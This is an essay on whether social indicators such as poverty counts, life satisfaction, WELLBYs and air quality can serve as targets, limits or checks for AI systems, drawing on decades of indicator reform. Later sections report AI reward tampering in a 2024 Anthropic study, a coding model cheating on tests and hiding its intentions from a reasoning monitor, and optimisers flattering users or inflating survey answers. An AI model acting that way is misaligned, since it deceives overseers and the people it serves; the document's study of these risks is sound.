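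Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* that this problem extends well beyond flattery. They reviewed research on what people gain from AI immediately and what they may lose over time. In one year-long study they cite, cancer specialists' productivity rose at first while their expertise gradually eroded. They also found lasting benefits, including less loneliness among people who already had a moderate number of social ties. The review does not show how common these harms or benefits are, and the researchers accept that training on short-term ratings is only one possible cause of the harms.

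Training on longer-term outcomes would be much harder than training on a thumbs-up, which arrives within seconds and refers to one answer. To find out whether a chatbot has affected someone's friendships, a company would have to ask about them weeks later, keep a comparison group, and persuade people to report on a part of their lives they may not want it to measure.

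## Which outcomes could serve as targets, limits or checks

People who deploy an AI system can use a social statistic as a target, a limit or a check. A target is a statistic the system tries to improve as much as it can. A limit is a level the system must not cross while it pursues something else. A check only helps people see how things are going, and the system isn't rewarded for improving it. A statistic that would be dangerous as a target may still be a useful check.

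### Six tests

Past targets suggest six questions to ask about any candidate:

- Do people value the thing for its own sake? Patients want shorter waits, so English hospitals did some good by shortening them. Enemy bodies in Vietnam were worth nothing in themselves.
- Who is left out? Follow-up patients at the Bristol eye hospital had no target, and some went blind.
- How late do the figures arrive?
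- Can anyone tell whether the system caused a change? Researchers could estimate what the English targets did because Scotland had not adopted them.
- Can somebody independent check the figure? Only Washington's police recorded what a stolen bicycle was worth.
- What is the cheapest way to move the number without helping anyone?

Delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for ministries. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) point out that well-being changes slowly while AI systems optimise quickly. A system that adjusts its plans daily would make about 1,100 adjustments before receiving a figure that takes three years to arrive.

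The last question matters most when a measure is used as an objective, because an optimiser searches for the easiest way to raise the number. It matters less when the measure is used as a check, as long as the system has no incentive to change the number.

### The UN's list of candidates

The dashboard that governments are now debating at the UN is the most recent international list of candidates. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP divided its 31 indicators into four parts:

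- Foundational principles (5 indicators): deaths in armed conflict, discrimination, violence by partners, greenhouse gas emissions and the state of biodiversity.
- Current well-being (14): income, work, health, education, safety, life satisfaction, loneliness, public services, air and water.
- Equity and inclusion (6): the distribution of income and wealth, poverty, overlapping deprivations, women's pay and rural roads.
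- Sustainability and resilience (6): what a country passes on to its future, including buildings and machines, natural assets, and trust between people.

The group left out what it calls enablers, such as research and technological capacity, because it wanted to measure outcomes and not the means of reaching them. This rule also makes sense for an AI objective, since a system rewarded for providing a means can provide it where it does no good. The group did not follow the rule strictly. One indicator is the share of rural people who live within 2 km of an all-season road, and a road helps only people who have somewhere to go and a way to get there.

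Much of the data is old. The group puts the average lag for several indicators at two to four years, and some lag longer. In early 2026, the newest figures for fine particles in city air were from 2019, and the biodiversity series ended in 2014. Only 18 percent of countries had data on satisfaction with public services. Rich countries can publish sooner. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published life satisfaction figures for January to March 2026 by September, in *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). But the ONS updates only seven headline measures every quarter, and it moved its full dashboard to a yearly schedule because the data arrive at different times.

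The expert group wants legal commitments, investigators' reports and strong institutions to cover torture and other abuses that numbers cannot represent. For an AI system, that means forbidding the acts themselves, because if torture were one term in a score, enough progress on the other terms could outweigh it.

### Seven candidates compared

The table applies the six tests to seven candidates, most of them from the UN dashboard. The column on data describes international figures.

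| Candidate | Valued for itself? | Who is left out? | Data | Can one system's effect be traced? | Independent check | Cheapest empty gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-adjusted income | Partly | People who rely on free services | Inequality figures about every three years | Rarely | Tax records | Replace free services with a smaller cash payment |
| Healthy life expectancy | Yes | People already in poor health | Newest from 2021 | Rarely | Death records, but not for illness | Persuade people to call their health good |
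| Poverty headcount | Yes | The very poorest | Often years old | Yes, for cash payments | Separate household surveys | Take from the poorest to lift those just below the line |
| Homicide | Yes | Victims of other crimes | Newest from 2023 | Only in large populations | Death certificates | Record killings as accidents |
| Fine particles in city air | Mainly for health | Rural people, and anyone breathing smoke indoors | Newest from 2019 | Yes, in a trial | Satellites and portable sensors | Clean the air around the monitors |
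| Life satisfaction | Yes, if answers are sincere | Children and people in institutions | Yearly | Only in a trial | Behaviour, indirectly | Change the answers |
| Trust or loneliness | Partly | People in institutions | Trust from 2022, loneliness yearly | Only in a trial | Behaviour, indirectly | Persuade people to trust, or give them a chatbot |

### Income and health

Inequality-adjusted income, the simpler of the expert group's two proposed headline numbers, is based on disposable income, which is what households have after paying taxes and receiving cash benefits. This measure leaves out free public services, although the group wants statisticians to include them in future. Suppose a government closes free clinics that were worth $500 a year to each poor family and gives each of those families $300 a year in cash instead. Measured income rises, measured inequality falls and the government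 saves $200 per family, but each family is $200 a year worse off.

Healthy life expectancy is the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health if today's conditions last. The British version combines death rates with the share of people at each age who describe their health as good. If life expectancy is 80, and five more people in every hundred at each age start saying "good" instead of "fair", healthy life expectancy rises by 5 percent of 80, or four years, even if nobody's health has improved. The actual British figure has been falling, according to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026).

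The British version of this measure also gives a system no reason to keep sick people alive, because someone who lives ten more years in poor health adds nothing to it. The World Health Organization's version, which the UN dashboard uses, counts part of each such year, depending on how severe the illness is. A system maximising either version would still favour people who were likely to stay well.

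### How a headcount rewards the wrong help

A poverty headcount is the share of people whose income falls below a line. The expert group would fix the line at its level in a base year. A line that follows middle incomes can fall in a recession, which makes poverty appear to shrink. Fixing the line prevents this but leaves a worse loophole open.

Suppose the line is $10 a day and a village has six poor people, three on $9 and three on $4. An AI system can choose between three plans:

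| Plan | Cost per day | People below the line | Total shortfall | Total squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 6 | $21 | 111 |
| Give $1 to each person on $9 | $3 | 3 | $18 | 108 |
| Give $1 to each person on $4 | $3 | 6 | $18 | 78 |
| Take $1 from each person on $4 and give it to those on $9 | $0 | 3 | $21 | 147 |

Taking money from the poorest is the best plan by the headcount, because it halves the number of people in poverty without any extra spending. Spending $3 to help the poorest looks like a waste by the same measure. The total shortfall, which adds up how far each person is below the poverty line, falls by the same amount whether a dollar goes to someone on $9 or someone on $4.

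The last column squares each person's shortfall before adding, so someone $6 below the line counts 36 times as much as someone $1 below. The economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed this measure in 1984. By this measure, helping the poorest is clearly the best plan and taking money from them is the worst. Squaring is still a choice of weights, but it directs the system towards the people in greatest need.

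### Homicide and dirty air

The murder rate is closer than most statistics to what people care about, and it is harder to fake than most crime figures because in many countries doctors certify deaths separately from the police. The expert group notes that it misses a lot, since theft is more common than violence in many places. Another weakness appears only when someone tries very hard to lower the rate. El Salvador's government has detained more than 80,000 people under emergency powers first declared in 2022, and recorded homicides fell to about 2 per 100,000 people in 2024, among the lowest rates in the Americas. Much of the fall was real, but many of the detained had no fair trial, and the government's count left out people killed in clashes with the police. Telling an AI system only to minimise murders would not rule out detaining people without fair trials or leaving some killings out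 of the count.

Chance can also hide real changes in smaller places. A city that averages 10 murders a year will usually have between 4 and 16 even if the underlying risk stays the same, so nobody would notice if an AI system caused one more.

Fine particles are specks of soot and dust small enough for people to breathe deep into their lungs. Automatic monitors can measure them every hour, although the international statistics take years to appear. Hourly readings make it much easier to trace an AI system's effect. A city could let an AI system run its traffic lights in randomly chosen weeks and compare the air in those weeks with the air in the rest.

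The main weakness of air quality as a target is how it is monitored. In 2016 environmental officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into air monitors to lower the readings. An AI system with no access to the monitors could still lower the readings by sending lorries down streets without monitors, much as Chinese officials concentrated on cleaning up factories upstream of water monitoring stations. Inspectors could make this harder by moving portable sensors to places the system cannot predict.

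### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

Since 2011 the ONS has asked people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) explains how officials can use the answers when they compare policies. They can measure a policy's effects in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a change of one point in one person's life satisfaction for one year.

The Treasury converts WELLBYs into money to compare them with other costs and benefits. HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction* gives the original value as £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from the value the Treasury already used for a year of healthy life, and the high one comes from research on what people would pay to be more satisfied, as the Treasury's background paper explains. In 2024 prices the value is £15,920, according to Isaac Parkes of the London School of Economics.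 A befriending scheme that raised 200 people's satisfaction by half a point for a year would produce 100 WELLBYs, worth about £1.6 million.

The method is still in official use. In June 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that the latest edition of the Treasury's appraisal rules reaffirmed the importance of well-being (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

Supporters of the WELLBY argue that people's answers already give health and income the right weights, but somebody still has to decide how to weigh one person against another. The Treasury counts every point equally, so lifting someone from 2 to 3 is worth the same as lifting someone from 8 to 9. Its guidance cites an estimate that about 1 percent of people gave low answers to all four of the ONS's well-being questions between 2014 and 2016. A system maximising WELLBYs would help these people only if each pound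 spent on them raised scores by at least as much as a pound spent on people who were already content.

The ONS's headline measure is the share of adults with low satisfaction, which was 5 percent in early 2026. It focuses attention on unhappy people, but because it only counts how many score 4 or below, it improves when someone moves from 4 to 5 but not when someone moves from 1 to 4.

Social measures can leave out whole groups of people. Parkes is proposing a separate unit for children because there is no equivalent of the WELLBY for them, and the ONS warns that its household surveys may not represent people in institutions such as care homes.

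### Do the numbers mean the same thing to everyone?

In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang made the more basic criticism that survey answers rank feelings but do not show how far apart they are. Someone who answers 7 is presumably more satisfied than they would be at 6, but the step from 6 to 7 may be larger or smaller than the step from 7 to 8.

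The way survey answers correspond to feelings can change which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The second town has the higher average, 6.5 against 6. Now suppose that on some perfect scale of feeling, the people who answer 4, 6 and 9 are at 30, 60 and 80. The first town's average is then 60 and the second's is 55, so the order of the towns reverses even though the survey answers are the same.

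Bond and Lang showed that researchers can rule out such reversals only under strict conditions that real data are unlikely to meet. They were able to reverse the standard results in all nine well-known areas of happiness research they examined, including the Easterlin paradox, by stretching the scale in ways they considered plausible. They also found signs that different groups use the same scale differently.

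Later work gives some reassurance that the steps on a satisfaction scale are roughly equal. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, followed about 700,000 people in Britain, Germany and Australia. People who reported lower satisfaction with their job, home or partner were more likely to leave it later, and the likelihood changed by a fairly similar amount with each step on the scale. Such a regular pattern would be unlikely if the steps differed wildly in size.

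Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2023) addressed the other problem, that people use rating scales differently, in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. They asked people to rate things that should get the same answer from everyone, and used the differences in their ratings to estimate how each person used the scale. They found large differences in scale use, which were related to characteristics such as age and education. Correcting for these differences changed some results.

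For a government comparing policies, Bond and Lang's criticism is probably too strict. Prices do not measure welfare on a perfect scale either, and answers that predict whether people leave their jobs clearly contain information. The spacing between points on the scale matters much more when an optimiser is used, because it will direct spending to the people whose answers cost the least to raise. If those answers are near the top of the scale and the steps there turn out to be small, the optimiser will have spent its budget where it did the least good.

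### Changing answers instead of lives

The evidence for these scales comes from surveys in which no AI system was trying to influence people's answers, and those answers are easily influenced. *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, by the economist Angus Deaton (2012), examined a large daily poll that sometimes asked people about politics just before asking them to rate their lives. The political questions lowered the average rating by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

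British life satisfaction averaged 7.7 in early 2019, 7.3 during the pandemic in early 2021, and 7.5 in early 2026. The order of a questionnaire could move answers by 0.6 points, more than the 0.4-point fall between 2019 and 2021, although the two figures come from surveys with different questions. At the Treasury's rate, 0.6 points would be worth about £9,600 per person a year.

An AI assistant that talked with 100,000 people every day, with their life satisfaction as its objective, could encourage them to compare themselves with people who are worse off, or bring up happy memories around the time of the survey. If this raised the average answer by 0.3 points for a year, it would produce 30,000 WELLBYs, worth about £478 million. Repairing damp homes for 2,000 people would produce 1,000 WELLBYs if it raised each person's satisfaction by half a point for a year, and it would cost far more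 than the conversations.

Forbidding the system to influence how people see their lives would be a poor solution. A therapist who teaches someone to stop dwelling on old failures changes that person's life as well as their survey answers. One way to check whether more than the answers changed is to look at behaviour, such as whether people stay in their jobs or see their friends more. This works only if the system isn't rewarded for that behaviour, since otherwise it will target the behaviour too.

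### Trust and loneliness

The UN dashboard includes the share of people who say that most people can be trusted. Trust makes life easier when other people are trustworthy, but people who trust a swindler can lose money. An AI system could raise the figure by persuading people to be less careful or by hiding news of fraud from them. Researchers drop wallets in the street and count how many are returned, which is a good independent check on whether trust is justified.

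The dashboard measures loneliness by the share of people who felt lonely for much of the previous day. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) explains how this kind of score can stay the same while someone's relationships get worse. The person may spend fewer hours with family, have fewer people to call when ill, or become less close to their remaining friends. A chatbot could keep them company in the evenings well enough that they never report feeling lonely.

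That comfort also depends on a company. Ruan and colleagues cite a newspaper report about a woman in love with a ChatGPT persona that lost its memories of her about every 30,000 words. This happened about once a week, and each time she grieved as if after a breakup. Some people become less lonely with a chatbot and lose nothing by it, but the loneliness score alone is not enough to identify them.

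### Proposals made for AI

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, made an early attempt to bring such indicators into AI development. *IEEE 7010* (Schiff and Ayesh, 2020) describes its recommended practice for assessing how AI systems affect well-being. Under this practice, developers first analyse whom their system may affect, then consult those people and collect data, and repeat the process as the system changes.

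*Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) praises the standard for covering twelve areas of life, including health, work, community and the environment. Used as checks, its indicators might show the makers of a self-driving car that their product could increase air pollution, which a driving safety test would not reveal. The standard is voluntary. Van der Maden and colleagues note that researchers still don't know whether the available measures are good enough or what would happen if AI systems optimised them.

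Ruan and colleagues go further. They propose a measure called Return on Flourishing, modelled on a company's return on investment:

return on flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources used

Flourishing is a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Their main criticism of the WELLBY is that a single satisfaction score can hide deterioration in one of these areas. They would therefore approve an AI project only if it met five conditions:

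- The total effect is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important area of well-being falls below an agreed threshold.
- No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under different weights, measures and time periods.
- No feasible alternative would do better.

They illustrate this with an imaginary company whose new AI system raises output by 15 percent and cuts errors by 12 percent, while its workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning. The project would be a success in an ordinary business case, but under their rules the company would have to redesign it.

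The conditions are more useful than the formula, because a ratio can favour a cheap programme that achieves little. Suppose a leaflet raises flourishing by 2 units for £1,000 and a clinic raises it by 500 units for £500,000. The leaflet has twice the return, so a system maximising the ratio would fund only the leaflet. Some of the suggested indicators, such as the divorce rate, are also ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues themselves warn that more people using support services could mean worse conditions or better access.

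Ruan and colleagues also suggest giving AI systems a reward that adds flourishing to profit, with flourishing counting for more as goods become abundant. That reward contains none of the five safeguards. They do say clearly that their measure is not ready for this use. Nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial or randomised experiment.

### A welfare formula that learning agents exploited

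Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, did test a formula, at least in simulation. The Human Utility Factor is meant to tell governments how much automation is good for people, and it multiplies three numbers:

human utility = agency × well-being × economic stability

Agency depends on employment, on whether wages cover the cost of living, and on what happens to the hours that automation saves. Well-being rises as people get more time for family and rest. Economic stability combines output, inequality and employment. Kandasamy expected that multiplying the parts would prevent a gain in one from making up for a loss in another.

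One set of simulated decision-makers followed Kandasamy's mathematical solution, while another knew only the score and learned by trial and error. In an economy modelled on the United States, the best score predicted by the solution was about 0.9, with no automation. The learning agents automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour week and scored between 1.4 and 1.7. Well-being more than doubled, while agency fell from about 0.95 to about 0.7. Multiplying agency by well-being did not prevent the agents from trading one for the other, because 0.7 × 2.2 is still far more than 0.95 × 1.

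Kandasamy reports that wages had fallen below the living wage, so people had free time but too little money to enjoy it. The fall in agency alone does not prove this, since agency also drops when people do not get the full benefit of the hours saved. But the broader result is believable, and it arises partly because the formula counts lost working hours as possible family time, much as Nordhaus and Tobin counted the idle hours of the unemployed as leisure. Kandasamy concludes that governments should separately enforce a minimum level of redistribution, whatever the total score.

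The simulation keeps important relationships fixed, does not distinguish between kinds of jobs, and does not fully model what happens when people who lose their wages stop buying things. Kandasamy also notes that AI tools could increase workers' agency by making them more capable, which the formula does not account for.

A companion index has a simpler problem. Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, multiplies GDP per person by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so that inequality lowers the result, and then divides by consumer prices. The result is relative to 2010:

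index = (1 − Gini) × real GDP per person ÷ consumer prices

But real GDP is already adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 40 percent while real output and inequality stay the same, the index falls by 29 percent. Kandasamy argues that the second adjustment is justified because households buy different things from those the country produces, and expects its effect to be small compared with that of inequality. In the United States, however, the rise in consumer prices between 2010 and 2024 lowers the index by about 30 percent, while the rise in the Gini coefficient that Kandasamy reports, from 0.400 to 0.418, lowers it by 3 percent.

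An AI system maximising this index would count some recessions as improvements. If output fell by 4 percent and prices by 5 percent, the index would rise by about 1 percent. Kandasamy suggests recalculating the index with inflation removed only once, but has not yet done so. Until then, the gap Kandasamy reports between GDP and the index in all seven large economies studied is weak evidence that inequality is offsetting growth.

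### Sorting the candidates

Two of the seven outcomes could be targets if the system has a fixed budget, a short list of permitted actions and an end date.

The level of fine particles in the air could serve as a target. An AI system could adjust traffic lights and bus timetables to reduce it, while inspectors control the sensors and a limit applies to how much longer journeys may take. The sensors would have to cover the surrounding villages, because the system could otherwise lower the readings by sending traffic there.

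The other possible target is poverty, if the system minimises the total squared shortfall from the poverty line and not the number of poor people. The system could divide a fixed fund among households on a register that somebody else maintains, but it should not also control taxes. Suppose the poverty line is $10, one person has nothing and ten people have exactly $10 each. Taking $1 from each of the ten and giving it to the one who has nothing cuts the total squared shortfall from 100 to 10, but raises the number of poor people from one to ten. People would disagree about whether this is acceptable, so it should be a political decision.

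The headcount is useful here as a limit. If the system is not allowed to let the number of poor people rise, it cannot make this trade without permission. Homicide also works better as a limit than as an objective. A system that manages street lighting or police patrols in a large city should have to stop if murders clearly increase, but it should not be free to do whatever it takes to eliminate them. These limits need to be separate from the score, since Kandasamy's learning agents found a way to trade away anything included in it.

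Healthy life expectancy and inequality-adjusted income are useful as checks on whether a country is doing well over several years, but the figures arrive too late to stop an AI system, and too many other things affect them. Figures available sooner, such as weekly deaths or the incomes of the poorest households, could serve as limits in the meantime.

Life satisfaction, trust and loneliness are also best used as checks. They can reveal harm that nobody thought to measure, but a system that talks to people can too easily change how they answer surveys. Someone other than the system's developer should run the surveys, and they should include both people the system serves and similar people it doesn't.

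Even a check can slowly become a target. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users report the highest life satisfaction. If all 20 are equally good and chance typically moves each result by 0.1 points, the chosen version will score about 0.19 points above average by luck alone. If some versions are slightly better at flattering users into reporting higher satisfaction, the company will tend to pick one of those, even though it trained none of them to flatter.

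## Which lessons of indicator reform carry over to AI

Statisticians have spent decades fixing flaws in social indicators, and most of their fixes have an obvious counterpart for AI systems. Some would work better with AI systems than they did with government ministries. Others worked only because the officials who acted on the indicators were slow and mostly wanted what the public wanted, and nobody can assume either about an AI system.

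### Several indicators in place of one

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on the limits of GDP. In their 2009 report, they advised governments to focus more on people's well-being and less on production, and to look at health, education, political voice, social ties and other aspects of life side by side. They argued that a single index combining present well-being with prospects for the future would be as unusable as a gauge that combined a car's speed and its remaining petrol in one number.

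The UN's dashboard of 31 indicators follows this advice, and Stiglitz sat on the group that chose them. Cobb and Rixford had argued nearly the opposite in 1998. They think the most powerful work on indicators has concentrated on a single issue, because a long list gives readers no story and no idea what to do. The American *Social Indicators* volumes contained hundreds of charts and had very little effect. Oregon's list of benchmarks grew from 158 indicators to 272 before the state cut it to 92.

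Cobb and Rixford are probably right about how to persuade the public, and the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP accepts that a detailed dashboard is not always the best way to reach people. But people who supervise an AI system are in the same position as the driver in the commission's example, who needs to notice that the petrol is running out rather than be persuaded of anything. Cobb and Rixford also recommend measuring the same thing in several ways, so that nobody mistakes one number for reality. Their advice is therefore consistent with giving an AI system one or two outcomes to improve while people watch a longer list for side effects.

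The length of that list still matters, even though software can follow 272 figures every hour. If each figure has a 5 percent chance of raising a false alarm in a given month, the supervisors will get about 14 a month and may stop reading them. With 31 figures, they would get one or two.

### Did well-being budgets change decisions?

New Zealand tried harder than most countries to make its government act on a broad set of indicators. Its finance minister, Grant Robertson, delivered the first Wellbeing Budget in May 2019, and Mintrom (2019) writes that people were already hailing it as a major innovation before then. A 2020 law required finance ministers to state well-being objectives before each budget and explain afterwards how these had guided their decisions. It also required the Treasury to report on the nation's well-being every four years.

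*Towards a wellbeing economy*, a study of budgets in New Zealand and Australia, found that both governments struggled to choose measures, work out how they were connected and get reliable data. The effect on spending seems to have been small. New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) cites an assessment by Derek Gill, who found no appreciable difference to the major budget decisions, although some small programmes benefited. The approach was never tested in normal conditions, because the pandemic arrived less than a year after the first Wellbeing Budget.

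The law was also easy to satisfy, because an objective could concern anything the government believed would support long-term well-being. In 2024 a new government declared that its general policy goals were also its well-being objectives. The New Zealand Government's *Budget 2026* does the same, for goals that include restoring discipline to public spending.

The Treasury considered a stricter law that would require ministers to name outcomes the public could later check. It recommended repeal instead, partly because it thought future governments would be more likely to abolish strict rules. Most respondents to a 2018 consultation had supported the requirement, but the Treasury consulted only public bodies on the repeal, and its own reviewers criticised it for this. The public could comment on New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025), and WEAll Aotearoa's *Public Finance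 Act Submission* called the repeal a significant step backward. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* removed the requirements from 1 July 2026.

A narrower New Zealand law has lasted longer. It requires every government to set three-year and ten-year targets for reducing child poverty. SGI's *New Zealand Report* (2024) notes that UNICEF saw "good progress", although rates were still relatively high, particularly among Māori and Pasifika children. This alone does not show whether the targets caused the progress, but a minister cannot meet the targets by relabelling a spending plan.

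Wales kept its law, the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, in which the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, set seven well-being goals for public bodies. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future* (2026) reviews the law's first ten years. According to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee found that public bodies still put short-term budgets ahead of long-term thinking and that the law gives nobody enough power to stop them. Mick Antoniw, formerly the Welsh government's chief legal adviser, told the committee that the law risked becoming a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise", the Caerphilly Observer reported. The law may have influenced some decisions. In 2019 the first minister cancelled a motorway near Newport that the Future Generations Commissioner had opposed, but he also said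 the country could not afford it.

Cobb and Rixford warn that measuring a problem does not make anyone act on it. In the 1970s, researchers developed indicators of noise and linked noise to stress, but governments did little to reduce it. Photographs of dead fish did more than measurements to bring about the water pollution laws of the same period.

This lesson reverses for an AI system. Cobb and Rixford imagine a city that measures the total length of its pavements to show how pedestrian-friendly it is, and they expect no effect on policy. An AI system with that figure as its objective and a construction budget would lay pavement wherever it was cheapest, perhaps around empty fields. Reformers struggled for decades to connect indicators to action, but an AI system acts on its objective automatically. A bad indicator that a ministry would have ignored can therefore do damage.

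### Floors that other gains cannot buy out

A floor is a minimum level of one outcome that must be met regardless of gains elsewhere. It prevents a good average from hiding a disaster. American law has long treated clean air this way. The Clean Air Act of 1970 requires limits that protect people's health, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that regulators may not consider the cost of compliance when they set them. Total emissions of the main pollutants have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1970, though the law was not the only reason. Some areas also polluted less on the days when pollution was measured. Many monitors took a sample only every sixth day, and the economist Eric Zou showed with satellite data in 2021 that the air was dirtier on the days in between.

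An AI system's designers might try to build a floor by subtracting a penalty from its score:

score = gain in income − 5 × (points of health below the floor)

Suppose a plan adds 40 to income and pushes health 6 points below the floor. With a fixed penalty of 5 per point, the plan scores 40 − 30 = 10, so the system goes ahead. A large enough gain can outweigh any fixed penalty. Engineers can instead keep raising the penalty for as long as the system pushes health below the floor. At 7 per point, the plan scores 40 − 42 = −2 and the system rejects it.

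Ted Moskovitz and colleagues tested limits of this kind on language models in 2023. They scored each answer in several ways and found that each score was a useful guide only up to a certain point. Automatically adjusting the weight on each score to keep it within its useful range worked better than using fixed weights. But to find those points, they needed some access to the true measure of quality, which a government would not have for social welfare.

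Ruan and colleagues include floors among their conditions for approving an AI project, and they don't want the company deploying the system to set those floors alone. They also point to a benchmark for language models that combines seven areas of flourishing in a geometric mean. This penalizes a low score in one area but, unlike a floor, doesn't rule it out.

The floor for an AI system has to be a level that people would accept. A council that must spend at least 10 on care for old people may go on spending 70 out of habit or kindness, but an AI system that gets no credit for care will cut it to exactly 10. Officials could set many legal minimums barely above disastrous levels because few services ever came near them.

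### Counting what is left for the future

Tracking stocks of capital, such as machines, forests and skills, shows the depletion that GDP leaves out. Partha Dasgupta's 2021 review for the UK Treasury cites estimates that the world's stock of machines, buildings and roads per person doubled between 1992 and 2014, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 percent.

Botswana began using a simple version of the idea in the 1990s, because much of its public revenue came from diamonds:

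ratio = public spending that is not investment ÷ revenue that does not come from minerals

A ratio above 1 means that the government is using up its minerals to pay for everyday costs. The rule helped Botswana use its diamond wealth to build roads and schools. But it counted all spending on health and education as investment, whatever the results. AIDS was shortening lives in the same years, and a country could lose much of its human capital that way while its ratio stayed at or below 1.

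The matching rule for an AI system is to score what it leaves behind. Suppose a system runs a region's irrigation for five years and its only objective is the value of the harvests. Nothing in that objective rewards leaving groundwater for the sixth year. Its designers could add a value for the remaining water, but if they set it at $2 a unit and a farmer can turn a unit into $3 of crops, the system will still drain it. A stock that people cannot replace therefore needs a minimum level as well as a price.

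Skills and trust are the harder stocks to protect. If doctors who relied on AI slowly became less expert, no national account would record the loss. The expert group lists human, social and institutional capital alongside machines and nature, but says statisticians still have to develop common standards for measuring capital.

### Separating the people who measure from the people they judge

European countries adopted the Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1992, when formerly communist states were rebuilding statistical offices that had served their governments' propaganda. The UN's statisticians adopted the principles in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under the principles, statistical offices should choose methods on professional grounds and publish results impartially, and they must use people's answers only for statistics.

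There are no penalties for breaking the principles. Greece had badly understated its 2009 budget deficit. Andreas Georgiou took over its statistical office in 2010 and produced corrected figures, which the European Union's statisticians accepted. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for not putting the figures to a vote of his board. His figures stood, largely because an institution outside Greece had checked them.

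Neither an AI system nor its developer should produce the system's score or be able to edit it. Researchers at Anthropic showed the risk of such access in 2024, when they trained a language model on tasks it could easily game and then let it reach a copy of the code that set its reward. The model altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a version without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. The behaviour was rare even though the researchers had deliberately created the opportunity for it.

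A statistical office can be housed separately from the ministry it reports on, but AI systems are harder to separate because developers often use one language model to grade another. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tend to favour their own answers when they act as judges. An outside auditor therefore does not help much if it uses the same model.

### A second measure, kept out of training

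Until the early 1970s, Americans measured crime only through police records. Cobb and Rixford describe how these records could mislead even when the police were honest. Victims often need a police report to claim on insurance, for example, so recorded theft can rise simply because more people are insured. The government then began regularly surveying people about whether they had been victims of crime. Between 1973 and 1991, violent crime per person rose by about 80 percent in the police figures but hardly changed in the survey. Much of the apparent rise came from police recording a larger share of the crimes that occurred.

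The survey also has faults, since people forget what happened to them and a survey of victims cannot count murders. Cobb and Rixford warn against treating either source as the true figure. A gap between them shows only that somebody should investigate, but that can still be useful. When Argentina's government was publishing implausibly low inflation figures, the economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices online and found inflation nearly three times the official rate. In four other Latin American countries, his estimates roughly matched the official figures.

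In machine learning, the equivalent is a measure that engineers withhold from training. In 2025, OpenAI researchers showed the danger of using such a measure in training. They had a second model read a coding model's written reasoning, and it detected the coding model cheating on tests. When the researchers also penalised the coding model for suspicious reasoning, it kept cheating but learned to hide its intentions, which made the check less effective.

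Police officers did not know which households the crime survey's interviewers would visit, so they could not be especially helpful to those families. An AI system could remove this protection. An assistant that talks to everyone can influence all the answers at once, without knowing who is in the sample. Withholding a survey from training stops a system from learning to raise that survey's results directly, but it does not help if a general habit of flattery raises both the training score and the survey answers. The second measure therefore has to rely on a different kind of evidence, such as medical records or returned wallets.

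### Revising the measure

Indicators go out of date, and people learn to game them. The usual remedy is to revise them regularly, and the expert group wants the UN's statisticians to refine its dashboard periodically. But each revision is also a chance to cheat. Between 1979 and the mid-1990s, British governments changed the rules for counting unemployed benefit claimants about 30 times, and nearly every change lowered the figure. In 1998 the government made a survey based on the international definition of unemployment its main measure, which left ministers less room to adjust the figure.

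In an article for the Partnership on AI, Stray recommends revising AI objectives in a similar way. A company and the people affected would choose a measure of well-being together. The company would then find a proxy it can calculate and keep checking whether the measure still suits conditions or has caused side effects. Stray expects any metric to be useful for only a limited time.

Facebook took about three years to fully correct a flaw in how it ranked posts. From 2017, its formula counted an angry reaction as worth five likes. According to The Washington Post, employees warned early on that this could favour spam and abuse, and the company reduced the weight in steps until it reached zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and were no less active, but by that time millions of people had learned what kind of post the old formula rewarded.

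Developers can now update an objective much faster. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that they collected new human ratings and retrained their models about once a week, and that this improved the results. But faster updates don't fix a fault that the new ratings share with the old ones. OpenAI found this when recent approval from users helped make its chatbot sycophantic. And if the best evidence of harm takes three years to arrive, weekly updates will mostly respond to other evidence.

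### Asking the public

Reformers want the public to help choose indicators because every choice involves a value judgement. Cobb and Rixford support this aim but distrust the usual method of requiring everyone to agree, because it produces indicators that hardly challenge anyone. They prefer a 1998 report on Silicon Valley that was based on consultation with residents but did not seek a consensus. It documented falling wages among the lowest-paid quarter of workers at the height of a boom.

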